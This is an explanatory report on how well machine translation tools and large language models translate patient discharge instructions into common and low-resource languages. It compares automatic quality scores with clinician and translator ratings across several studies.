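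An equivalence test applies a margin in both directions. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, allowed 5 MQM points either way and found a difference of 1.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.5. The interval excludes zero, so there was probably a real difference between the human and machine translations, but it was well within the margin. With the penalty points described above, 5 MQM points would correspond to one critical error per 500 words.

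### What an average hides

A margin of 0.2 in the mean score can allow dangerous errors. If one section in 20 fell from a perfect 5 to a dangerous 1 and the other 19 stayed the same, the mean would fall by exactly 0.2. Even a smaller drop could include several dangerous errors.

For safety, the number of clinically impactful errors is more useful than the mean score, because tools with similar means can differ in how many harmful errors they make. In Wu and colleagues' study, three tools had similar overall means, from 3.50 to 3.79, but translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's. The study used four short instructions in three languages, so the difference in harmful errors could be due to chance.

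That number depends on the unit. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, report that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate were accurate for at least 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese. Patients receive whole documents, however. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, and errors are independent of one another, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one is:

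P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per sentence | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

At 90% accuracy, about seven in eight 20-sentence documents would contain at least one inaccurate sentence. Many of those inaccuracies would be harmless, so to estimate safety, the formula should use the rate of clinically impactful errors.

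Errors are not independent. A difficult term may recur throughout one sheet, and one translator may be careless, so errors cluster in fewer documents than the formula predicts. For Spanish, Martos and colleagues divided 34 instructions into 148 sections, about 4.4 each, and found clinically impactful errors in 10 machine-translated sections and 10 professionally translated ones. The formula predicts that about 26% of instructions would contain an error in each case. In fact, 23.5% of the machine translations (8 of 34) and 11.8% of the professional ones (4 of 34) did. The professionals' errors were more concentrated, so fewer families would have received a faulty sheet, although a gap of four documents could easily be chance.

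### BLEU and the reversed instruction

BLEU, the most common automatic score, measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference text. Let p₁ be the share of its single words found in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, then:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is 1 if the translation's length, c, is at least the reference's length, r, and exp(1 − r/c) if the translation is shorter. This brevity penalty stops a system from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

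Researchers normally compare a medical translation with one by a professional translator. They can also translate the text back into English and compare the result with the original, such as "do not take this medicine with food".

| Back-translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take this medicine with food | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 67 |
| never take this medicine with meals | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.85 | 43 |
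| take this medicine on an empty stomach | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

Every word sequence in the reversed instruction appears in the original, so it loses points only for being two words short, which gives it a score of exp(1 − 7/5), or about 0.67. The two safe versions score lower. The last scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the original, though some software adds a small correction that would raise its score slightly.

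In a full document, reversing the meaning of one sentence barely lowers the BLEU score. If a 243-word instruction, the median length in Martos and colleagues' sample, were translated perfectly except for a missing "do not" at the start of one sentence, it would score about 98.5 out of 100. Li, Zhou and colleagues note that BLEU gives every word the same weight, so losing the name of a medicine lowers the score no more than losing a filler word.

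BLEU also depends on how the software divides text into words. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared the models' translations with professional ones and got a BLEU of only 15.5 for Chinese, against 54.3 for the highest-scoring language. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces treats whole phrases as single words. This is a more likely cause of the low score than the one they give, which is the way Chinese characters correspond to English words, because both texts in that comparison were Chinese.

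### Scores based on characters and vectors

chrF applies a similar idea to sequences of up to six characters, so a word with a different ending still earns partial credit. This helps in languages that build long words from many parts. It does not help with the reversed instruction, which gets about 84, while "never take this medicine with meals" gets about 66.

Other scores use vectors that a language model computes from the text. BERTScore pairs each token in the translation with the most similar token in the reference, so "medication" gets nearly full credit for "medicine". COMET computes one vector each for the source, the translation and the reference, and a small network trained on past human ratings uses them to predict the rating a person would give. LaBSE computes one vector for each of two texts and measures the angle between them. Its developers trained it on sentences paired with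 their translations so that each pair gets similar vectors, so it can compare an English text directly with a Somali one.

These scores handle paraphrases better than BLEU, but they can still stay high when a translation drops a "not", since that changes only a small part of the text. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on LaBSE after the models translated them back into English, while the models' own translations averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. The models may have translated better than the professionals, but LaBSE may also reward staying close to the English wording, which a good translator gives up to make the text read naturally.

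### Do automatic scores work in low-resource languages?

Researchers validate an automatic score by checking whether it ranks translations in the same order as human raters. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The 2023 figures below come from Wang and colleagues, who used 17 sets of translations, mostly of Wikipedia sentences and mostly involving African languages. The 2025 figures come from Li, Wang and colleagues, who used news in ten African languages. Both studies tested chrF++, which adds short word sequences to chrF.

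| Score | What it needs | 2023 average | 2023, Somali only | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | A reference | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| chrF++ | A reference | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore | A reference and a model that covers the language | 0.32 | 0.35 | Not tested |
| COMET | The source, a reference, a model that covers the language, and human ratings to train on | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
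| LaBSE | A model trained on paired sentences in the language | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A correlation of 0.24 is very weak. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, BLEU would put two randomly chosen translations in the wrong order about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

COMET did fairly well in Somali, which its underlying model covers, but scored only 0.06 in Luo, which the model does not cover. The 2025 study's comparison, in which chrF++ looks much better than COMET, is biased because the filtering done before testing removed some of chrF's worst failures. To filter out careless ratings, Li, Wang and colleagues had removed translations that people rated among the best but whose chrF scores were among the worst, and the reverse.

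Training COMET on African languages helps. Li, Wang and colleagues' version reached a correlation of 0.63, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, after seeing five rated examples. Without a reference translation, Gemini's correlation fell only to 0.60. Hospitals need software that can predict quality without a reference, which is called quality estimation, because they have none for a sheet a doctor has just written. But even with a correlation of 0.63, a metric would put more than one pair of translations in four in the wrong order. Neither study tested medical instructions or Haitian Creole, so it is unknown how well any of these scores would detect a dangerous error in a Creole discharge sheet.

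## What do human reviewers find in common and in rare languages?

Human reviewers usually rate Spanish machine translations of medical instructions about as good as professional ones. Somali and Haitian Creole versions contain far more errors that could hurt a patient. Results for Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese mostly fall in between but vary a lot from study to study, partly because reviewers apply different standards.

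Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, put 100 emergency department instructions through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians judged 92% of the 647 sentences accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The clinicians thought 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. For example, a doctor's instruction to "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it for now, became "keep taking kidney medicine" in Chinese.

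*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Translate and a language model, ChatGPT-4, with professional translators in three languages, including Haitian Creole, a low-resource language. Clinicians rated translations of 20 standard instructions without knowing who or what had produced them. Both tools scored about as well as professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially clinically significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT-4 and 23.3% for Google Translate, compared with 8.3% for professionals.

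### Four languages at a Seattle hospital

Martos and colleagues provide the most informative comparison of machine and professional translation so far, using 34 instructions dated from May 2023 to May 2024. They tested Azure AI Translator, which is a neural translator and not a large language model, so the results do not directly show how well ChatGPT or Claude would do.

The hospital had considered a language model but decided against it. Its language services team preferred the neural translator's output in a trial of only two instructions per language. The informatics leaders also worried that a language model would hallucinate in texts for patients.

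In May 2023, Rao, McGee and Seideman, in *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, had GPT-3.5 translate a leaflet about care after circumcision. In both Russian and Vietnamese, GPT-3.5 replaced the last paragraph with invented text. A Russian-speaking translator also found that GPT-3.5's version of the warning signs, which include bleeding and a fever of 101 degrees or higher, did not match the English at all. Google Translate did not invent text in the same leaflet.

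Adapting the neural translator with the hospital's translated documents brought little improvement. Certified bilingual staff compared the adapted and standard versions on two instructions per language, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adapted version only in Vietnamese, so the hospital used it for that language and kept the standard version for Spanish and Chinese. It also used the standard version for Somali because it could not adapt the translator for that language.

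Adaptation did not improve the Spanish translations, even though Spanish had by far the most documents, perhaps because the translator had already been trained on plenty of Spanish medical text. The adapted versions differed mainly in their formatting and their more complex language. A hospital that adapts a translator with hard-to-read documents may therefore get hard-to-read translations. Two instructions per language are too few to show whether adaptation works in general.

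For the main comparison, two professional translators per language trained on six instructions, then each scored about half of the 148 sections. Neither had produced any of the translations. The table shows how many sections and how many whole instructions contained at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Instructions, machine | Instructions, professional |
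|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Only one of the 34 machine-translated Somali instructions was free of such errors. The translations averaged 2.59 for adequacy, which on the usual scale means they kept somewhat less than half of the information, and 2.08 for fluency, which means they were barely readable. The poor fluency may offer some protection, since a parent is more likely to ask for help with a garbled page than with a fluent one that gives the wrong dose.

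The Chinese translations scored well for adequacy (4.23) but poorly for meaning (3.31) and severity (3.45), so most of the information was there in some form but the sense was often wrong. In Spanish, the machine translations were clearly worse only in fluency, at 3.82 compared with 4.20.

Two of the researchers' examples show what raters counted as dangerous. An asthma plan describes a "yellow zone", in which the child does not feel well and needs rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The translation said the child does not feel well but left out the medicines. In the other example, the English sentence told parents to check before each feeding that the nasogastric tube was in the right place, and the translation called it a "test tube". A nasogastric tube runs through the nose to the stomach, and if it has slipped into the airway, the feed can go into the lungs. Raters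 were more lenient when a translation turned "lethargy" into "excessive sleeping", which they did not count as clinically impactful.

The table cannot show that Chinese is harder for the system than Vietnamese, because different people rated each language and some may have been stricter. Comparisons within a language are more reliable because the same translator scored both versions of each text. Imperfect blinding could explain some of the gap in Chinese and Vietnamese, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between error rates of 13% and 92%.

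### Language models in Spanish

The evidence for Spanish is strong, and reviewers sometimes rate machine translations above professional ones. In August 2024, Ray and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 20 sets of instructions written for individual children, and three professional translators compared the results with human translations. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, a review of 19 studies, Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026) report scores of 98.3 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 96.7 for the human translators. The human translations contained more mistranslations. Raters preferred GPT-4o's version 52% of the time and the human version 20% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time.

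Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 free-text emergency department instructions from the second half of 2024. Two physicians and two medical interpreters scored the Spanish translations, with 3 or lower meaning that a translation might be unfit for clinical use. Only one translation scored that low. A reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", but on further review the team accepted the term as one of several used in Spanish for the injury.

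None of the 100 translations failed, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would affect many patients in a busy emergency department. The disagreement over "concussion" suggests that even in Spanish, the right word may depend on where the patient comes from.

Kong and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco, used the same approach as the 2019 Google Translate study, which some of them had also worked on. They used ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate to translate 50 sets of emergency department instructions (316 sentences). Professional translators translated the results back into English, and physicians judged accuracy and potential harm. According to Elliott and colleagues, 16% of ChatGPT-4's Spanish instructions contained at least one inaccuracy and none contained a potentially harmful one. For Google Translate, the figures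 were 24% and 6%.

The senior author, Elaine Khoong, said in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that, based on this, she would consider machine translation for low-risk Spanish text. She also pointed out that studies usually compare machine translation with human translation, while in practice the alternative is often a page in English.

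### Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese

The California and Seattle studies reported very different error rates for Chinese. In California, Kong and colleagues found a potentially harmful mistranslation in 4% of the instructions translated by ChatGPT-4 and 6% of those translated by Google Translate. In Seattle, Martos and colleagues found a clinically impactful error in 88% of those translated by Azure AI Translator. Azure AI Translator may be worse, but the Seattle raters must also have applied a much stricter standard, because they found such an error in 59% of the professional translations.

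Several differences in method probably contributed. The California instructions averaged about six sentences, while the typical Seattle instruction had 243 words and so more room for errors. The Seattle raters read the Chinese itself, whereas the California physicians read English back-translations, and a human translator may unintentionally tidy up a clumsy sentence. The Seattle definition was also broad enough to include errors that would only delay care.

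This makes it risky to compare error rates across studies. The gap between machine and professional translations within a single study is more informative, but Kong and colleagues did not include professional translations. Their study is better for comparing tools. 24% of ChatGPT-4's Chinese instructions contained an inaccuracy of any kind, compared with 56% of Google Translate's.

Russian translations are less accurate than the amount of available text would suggest. Russian has a larger share of Common Crawl than Spanish, yet Kong and colleagues found at least one inaccuracy in 56% of ChatGPT-4's Russian instructions and 66% of Google Translate's. Sentence-level accuracy was about 89% and 80%, according to *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026). Rao and colleagues found an even larger difference between the languages, with GPT-3.5 mistranslating 35.6% of sentences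 in Russian and 3.8% in Spanish.

Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the Russian result to clinicians' long sentences, with several clauses and unusual word choices. This explanation is incomplete because the Spanish translations started from the same English sentences. Complex English may be harder to translate into Russian than into Spanish. Russian uses word endings to show each noun's role in the sentence, so longer sentences have more endings to get right. That would fit Qian and Scherrer's finding that models tend to do worse when two languages have less similar grammars.

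Some of the Russian errors were also minor. Rao and colleagues' Russian reviewer objected when a translation changed "8 a.m." to "8:00", which is a normal way to write the time in Russian. In the California study, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 6% of the instructions in each of Russian, Spanish and Chinese. ChatGPT-4 made them in 6% of the Russian instructions, 4% of the Chinese and none of the Spanish, but with 50 instructions per language, these results differ by at most three documents.

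Results vary most for Vietnamese. In a Seattle study, machine translations had about three times as many faulty sections as professional ones, even after adaptation. Rao and colleagues found errors in 24.2% of GPT-3.5's Vietnamese sentences and 10.6% of Google Translate's. But Elliott and colleagues summarize a Canadian test of Google Translate on five plain-language pamphlets about radiation therapy, in which Vietnamese and Spanish had the highest scores of five languages. Professional translations still scored higher than Google Translate in every language.

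In September 2024, Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in Vietnamese translations by ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot or Google Translate. However, they tested only four instructions of 65 to 109 words and used a single rater. Software alone is unlikely to explain why the share of Vietnamese instructions with a clinically impactful error would fall from 82% to none. The length of the texts and the strictness of the raters probably explain more of the difference.

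### Albanian, Tetun and languages of the Horn of Africa

Wu and colleagues chose Albanian and Brazilian Portuguese as their other two languages because many of their hospital's patients speak them. The choice of tool mattered most in Albanian, which has much less text online than Portuguese or Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 in Albanian, Copilot 3.56 and Google Translate 3.19. The difference between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate was statistically significant, although the paper gives the p-value as 0.01 in one place and below 0.001 in others.

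Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. ChatGPT-4 produced none in either language, though another rater might have judged its Albanian errors differently. The Albanian translator noted that ChatGPT-4 had translated the diagnosis inaccurately in two instructions and had dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", but did not rate any of this as harmful. The study also had no professional translations for comparison.

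The translators noted some problems that a fluent speaker without hospital experience could miss. Tools left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English or translated it without making clear which doctor to call. In the instruction about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments". Translators also objected when tools translated the name of a medicine, because the patient will need the English name at the pharmacy.

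Results for even smaller languages are mixed. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated translations of 50 question-answer pairs without knowing which translations were human. Half the pairs came from medical flashcards and half from a patient information site. For medical accuracy and fluency together, Gemini averaged 4.02 out of 5 and a professional translator averaged 4.43. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the Somali gap in Seattle.

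Gemini's prompt contained ten sample translations, and a second pass corrected the spelling using a set of rules and a list of words that models often get wrong. The researchers also kept improving the prompts after checking the output by hand. A doctor who pastes a discharge sheet into a chatbot does none of this. The texts were also not patient instructions, and the average of 4.02 does not measure how many errors were dangerous.

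Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, describes a small test with much worse results. Without seeing the English, the hospital's translators had to work out the meaning of phrases produced by ChatGPT or Google Translate. Both tools had produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Jue does not give the number of phrases or errors, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how often.

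The translators worked without the English text, as a patient would, unlike the raters in most of the larger studies. Patients have rarely served as raters in this research. Elliott and colleagues found that only one of their 19 studies involved members of the public and none involved patients.

### The results side by side

The table lists the studies by language and system. Where a row has several systems, their results are in the same order. The measures differ, so the most useful comparison is between the last two columns of a row.

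| Language | System | Study | Measure | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Google Translate | Khoong and colleagues | Sentences with potential for significant harm | 2% | Not tested |
| Spanish | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Kong and colleagues | Instructions with a potentially harmful error | 0%, 6% | Not tested |
| Spanish | Azure AI Translator | Martos and colleagues | Sections with a clinically impactful error | 7% | 7% |
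| Spanish | GPT-4o | Ray and colleagues | Quality score out of 100 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Spanish | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Overall rating out of 5 | 4.9 | Not tested |
| Spanish | GPT-3.5, Google Translate | Rao and colleagues | Sentences with an error | 3.8%, 18.1% | Not tested |
| Spanish and Portuguese | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Brewster and colleagues | Ratings out of 5 | Similar to professional | Similar to machine |
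| Portuguese | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Wu and colleagues | Mean rating out of 5 | 3.94, 3.69, 3.63 | Not tested |
| Chinese | Google Translate | Khoong and colleagues | Sentences with potential for significant harm | 8% | Not tested |
| Chinese | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Kong and colleagues | Instructions with a potentially harmful error | 4%, 6% | Not tested |
| Chinese | Azure AI Translator | Martos and colleagues | Sections with a clinically impactful error | 52% | 20% |
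| Russian | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Kong and colleagues | Instructions with a potentially harmful error | 6%, 6% | Not tested |
| Russian | GPT-3.5, Google Translate | Rao and colleagues | Sentences with an error | 35.6%, 41.6% | Not tested |
| Vietnamese | Azure AI Translator, adapted | Martos and colleagues | Sections with a clinically impactful error | 41% | 14% |
| Vietnamese | GPT-3.5, Google Translate | Rao and colleagues | Sentences with an error | 24.2%, 10.6% | Not tested |
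| Vietnamese | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Wu and colleagues | Mean rating out of 5 | 3.69, 3.63, 3.69 | Not tested |
| Albanian | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Wu and colleagues | Mean rating out of 5 | 3.75, 3.56, 3.19 | Not tested |
| Haitian Creole | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Brewster and colleagues | Rate of clinically significant errors | 33.3%, 23.3% | 8.3% |
| Somali | Azure AI Translator | Martos and colleagues | Sections with a clinically impactful error | 92% | 13% |
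| Tetun | Gemini 2.5 Flash | de Jesus and Nunes | Mean rating out of 5 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali | ChatGPT, Google Translate | Jue | Translators' comments | Nonsense and made-up words | Not tested |

In the studies that tested both common and rare languages, machine translations were about as safe as professional ones in Spanish and clearly worse in Haitian Creole and Somali. The pattern held for both a neural translation system and language models, and whether the raters were translators or clinicians, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one study.

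The amount of text in a language predicts the results only roughly. Russian has plenty of text and does poorly. Bengali is another exception. In Brewster and colleagues' 2025 trial of GPT-4o in six languages, raters put Armenian and Somali last but found Bengali close to professional quality. Yet Elliott and colleagues report that when a British team tested GPT-4 on a leaflet about epidurals, Bengali had the lowest fluency of five languages, at 2.7 out of 5. The leaflet had only 228 words, so either result could be partly luck. A hospital can't safely infer how well a tool translates one language from its results in another with a similar amount of text.

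Language models did better than Google Translate in several of these comparisons, including Chinese, Russian and Albanian. In Haitian Creole, ChatGPT-4 had a higher error rate than Google Translate, although with 20 instructions the difference may be due to chance. GPT-3.5 was worse than Google Translate in Vietnamese. Seattle Children's might therefore have gotten better Chinese translations from a language model, but it is much less clear that the Somali translations would have been usable.

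All of these systems are now old, and no study of patient instructions that names its model version used one released after 2024. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested newer models and found little difference between common and rare languages, but they used automatic scores instead of human raters.

### Standard leaflets and instructions for one patient

Several people usually check a standard leaflet before a hospital prints it, but instructions for one patient may contain a doctor's abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Khoong and colleagues found spelling or grammar problems in about 7% of the sentences in the emergency department instructions they studied. Google Translate got 20% of those sentences wrong in Spanish and 41% in Chinese, compared with about 7% and 18% of the other sentences.

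Sometimes the software accurately translated a doctor's typing error. One doctor had typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the patient would have read about a patch or spot on the back. An English speaker would guess what the doctor meant. The software also mistranslated abbreviations such as "ED" (emergency department), which became "education department" in Chinese. A language model that processes the whole sheet is more likely to translate the intended meaning, which may be one reason Carreras Tartak and colleagues got such good results from free text.

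Long or difficult sentences may also increase the risk. In the 2019 study, Spanish sentences were more likely to be harmful when the instructions were above an eighth-grade reading level. Kong and colleagues found a similar link with inaccuracies for ChatGPT-4 in Russian and Google Translate in Chinese. Brewster and colleagues found almost no link in their 2024 study, but they used standard instructions, which probably vary less in difficulty. Wu and colleagues found no link, but a physician wrote their four instructions for the study and colleagues polished them, so they were probably cleaner than most real ones.

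In Spanish, language models seem to translate different types of text about equally well. ChatGPT-4 did well on standard instructions, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well on instructions for individual patients. In Haitian Creole, the 33.3% error rate is for standard instructions only. The rate for a doctor's own notes is probably higher, but none of these studies measured it.

The Seattle results also apply mostly to standard text, because 27 of the 34 instructions came from templates. They are weaker evidence about free text, where machine translation would help most.

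## Have newer models and methods closed the gap?

The human ratings that show a wide gap between common and rare languages are mostly of models from 2024 or earlier. In March 2026, Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported that, by their main automatic score, newer models translated patient leaflets into Haitian Creole and Tagalog about as well as into Spanish. But no people rated those translations, and other scores in the same study still show a gap.

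### Four models and eight languages

The researchers chose 22 leaflets that already had professional translations in all eight languages. Half were vaccine information sheets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and half were American Cancer Society leaflets on topics such as a new diagnosis or the side effects of treatment. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) to translate every leaflet into every language, a total of 704 translations. Two are missing because a content filter stopped Kimi K2, probably over anatomical or disease terms. A hospital could run into the same problem with a leaflet on cervical cancer or a sexually transmitted infection.

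Anyaegbuna and colleagues then ran five automatic checks. In the first, each model translated its own output back into English, and LaBSE scored how close the result was in meaning to the original. In the second, a different model did the back-translation, in case a model is good at undoing its own mistakes. Software also compared the translations with the professional ones and with each other, and counted the English medical terms left untranslated.

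| Check | Languages of the two texts | High-resource | Low-resource | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by the same model (LaBSE) | English and English | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.066 |
| Back-translation by another model (LaBSE) | English and English | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.084 |
| Match with professional translation (COMET) | Both in the target language | 0.879 | 0.837 | Below 0.001 |
| Agreement between models (LaBSE) | Both in the target language | 0.945 | 0.937 | Below 0.001 |
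| English medical terms kept | Not applicable | 20.5% | 46.3% | Below 0.001 |

The p-values for the second, fourth and fifth checks also cover the medium-resource languages, Korean and Arabic. "Low-resource" here refers only to Tagalog and Haitian Creole.

The researchers base their main claim on the first row, where the low-resource languages score slightly higher. They caution that the study may be too small to detect a slight difference, but they also treat 0.05 as a meaningful difference in LaBSE. A rough calculation from the spread of their scores puts the true difference between 0.006 in favor of the high-resource languages and 0.014 in favor of the low-resource ones. The two groups would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, so the sample is large enough for the claim about LaBSE. It is harder to determine what a LaBSE score of 0.95 means for a patient.

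The paper also concludes that the choice of model matters less than the choice of language. That fits the comparison with professional translations, where the four models nearly tied (0.871 to 0.876). But back-translation scores varied more between models (from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5) than between languages (0.937 to 0.976). The type of leaflet mattered about as much as the model, with cancer leaflets averaging 0.984 and vaccine sheets 0.919.

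### What the scores can miss

Both checks that compared texts in the patient's own language found a gap. The two that found none compared the English original with a back-translation into English, which can hide errors because a strong model may guess what a bad sentence was supposed to mean. If a Tigrinya sheet tells a patient to take insecticide for an infection, a model translating it into English could easily write "antibiotic", because that is what patients take for infections.

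The metric may produce part of the COMET gap, because the usual version of COMET relies on a language model that was not trained on Haitian Creole. Neither pair of checks can show whether the Creole leaflets are as good as the Spanish ones.

A preference for literal wording may explain why most of the models scored above the professionals on LaBSE. When Claude Opus 4.5 translated the texts back into English, its own translations scored 0.987 and the professionals' scored 0.942. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 also scored above the professionals, and Gemini 3 Pro scored just below them. On BLEU, all four models beat the professionals by 8 to 14 points.

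The scores for long leaflets may also be unreliable. LaBSE's developers built it for sentences, and the standard version takes in at most 512 tokens, which is less than a two-page vaccine sheet. Unless the researchers split the leaflets, which they do not report doing, the score for a long leaflet reflects only its opening, and an error in the list of warning signs at the end would not affect the score.

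Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that agreement between the four models is independent evidence of quality, because a model with a systematic error would differ from the other three. Comparing models can reveal an error made by one of them, but not an error they all share. The four may share errors because they probably learned from many of the same web pages, including poor machine translations. They agreed least in Haitian Creole (0.934) and most in Arabic (0.973).

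The researchers considered whether Tagalog scores well only because the models leave so many English words in place. They found no correlation between English terms kept and LaBSE scores across the two low-resource languages combined (0.018), but this figure hides opposite results. In Haitian Creole, translations with more English terms scored lower (−0.380). In Tagalog they scored somewhat higher (0.189), although this could be chance. Tagalog was the only one of the eight languages with a positive correlation, so the English words may still partly explain its high scores.

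The researchers also tested for memorization, because the leaflets and their professional translations are public and may have been in the models' training data. They shuffled the sentences in ten leaflets and repeated the translations, expecting scores to fall if a model had relied on memorized text. Scores did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language. Claude Opus 4.5's Tagalog score fell by 6.0%, which the researchers accept may indicate partial memorization, while Gemini 3 Pro's Tagalog score rose by 3.0%. Shuffling is a weak test, because a model that has memorized the translation of each sentence can reproduce it in any order.

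Anyaegbuna and colleagues want bilingual clinicians to check a sample of the translations because automatic scores can miss dangerous errors. They tested no consent forms or clinical notes, and they say their data cannot justify relaxing human review of critical documents.

Several of the same researchers had proposed a much higher standard a month earlier, in February 2026. According to *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, a summary by the trade outlet Slator, an outside body should test a tool for an underrepresented language before any clinic uses it. The tool would pass if patients understood its translations at least as well as those of certified human translators. By that standard, the leaflet study is a reason to run a proper trial in Haitian Creole.

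### How good scores and bad ratings can both be right

In 2024, clinicians found potentially significant errors in a third of ChatGPT-4's Haitian Creole translations, and raters in the Seattle study found them in nearly every machine-translated Somali sheet. These results do not contradict the leaflet study, which tested newer models and did not include Somali. The earlier studies also counted harmful errors, while the leaflet study scored overall similarity.

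The type of text matters too. Nigatu and colleagues' 2025 study of Google Translate, the source of the "insecticide" example, tested 250 sentences of general health information from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 250 from hospital discharge summaries for both Amharic and Tigrinya. Across the two languages, 38.5% of the health information translations were inadequate, compared with 46.6% of the discharge translations. The difference in life-threatening errors was larger. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, 7.75% of those from discharge summaries contained such an error, compared with only one sentence of the health information.

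These rates are probably higher than a hospital would normally see. The researchers wanted a wide variety of errors, so they included many sentences that had changed a lot after translation into the target language and back. They also took the number of medical terms into account. Comparing the two kinds of text is more useful than looking at either rate alone, and it suggests that polished leaflets, like those in the 2026 study, are easier to translate.

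Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not run an older model through the same checks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in Haitian Creole is real. Scoring the 2024 translations with LaBSE would be an easy way to find out. If ChatGPT-4's faulty Creole also scored about 0.95, the newer models' scores would provide almost no evidence about safety.

Another test used texts that models are unlikely to have memorized. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (*OpenWHO*, 2025) collected professionally translated courses from a WHO training site that required a login. They searched two large collections of web text and found none of the course content. They then had four systems translate a course on hand hygiene into nine languages with small or moderate amounts of available text, including Somali, Albanian and Tetun. Every system scored 7 to 12 points lower on chrF++ in these languages than in French,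 Russian and Spanish.

Some of that gap may come from grammar, since a small error in a long Georgian or Kazakh word lowers the score in a way it would not in a language more like English. This study had no human raters either, but its results don't support the idea that the gap has closed, at least for mid-2025 models.

### What helps in a weak language

A hospital can choose its translation system and change the input it gives that system, though it can't increase the amount of Somali text on the web. The table shows the measured effect of several methods. In the chrF++ rows, scores out of 100 measure how closely a translation matches a professional one.

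| Method | Language and text | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document instead of single sentences | Nine languages, hand hygiene course | 51.7 chrF++ | 55.3 chrF++ |
| Ten sample translations in the prompt | Tetun, medical education | 44.1 chrF++ | 44.6 chrF++ |
| Ten sample translations in the prompt | Bislama, disaster relief | 37.8 chrF++ | 45.4 chrF++ |
| Glossary and past translations, compared with ten samples | Tetun, medical education | 44.6 chrF++ | 47.9 chrF++ |
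| Rewording the English first | Amharic, discharge summaries | Not applicable | 3.6 percentage points fewer high-risk errors |
| Translating through Arabic | Tigrinya, discharge summaries | Not applicable | 6.8 percentage points fewer high-risk errors |
| Fine-tuning | Tetun, medical exam questions | 55.2% correct answers | 60.9% correct answers |

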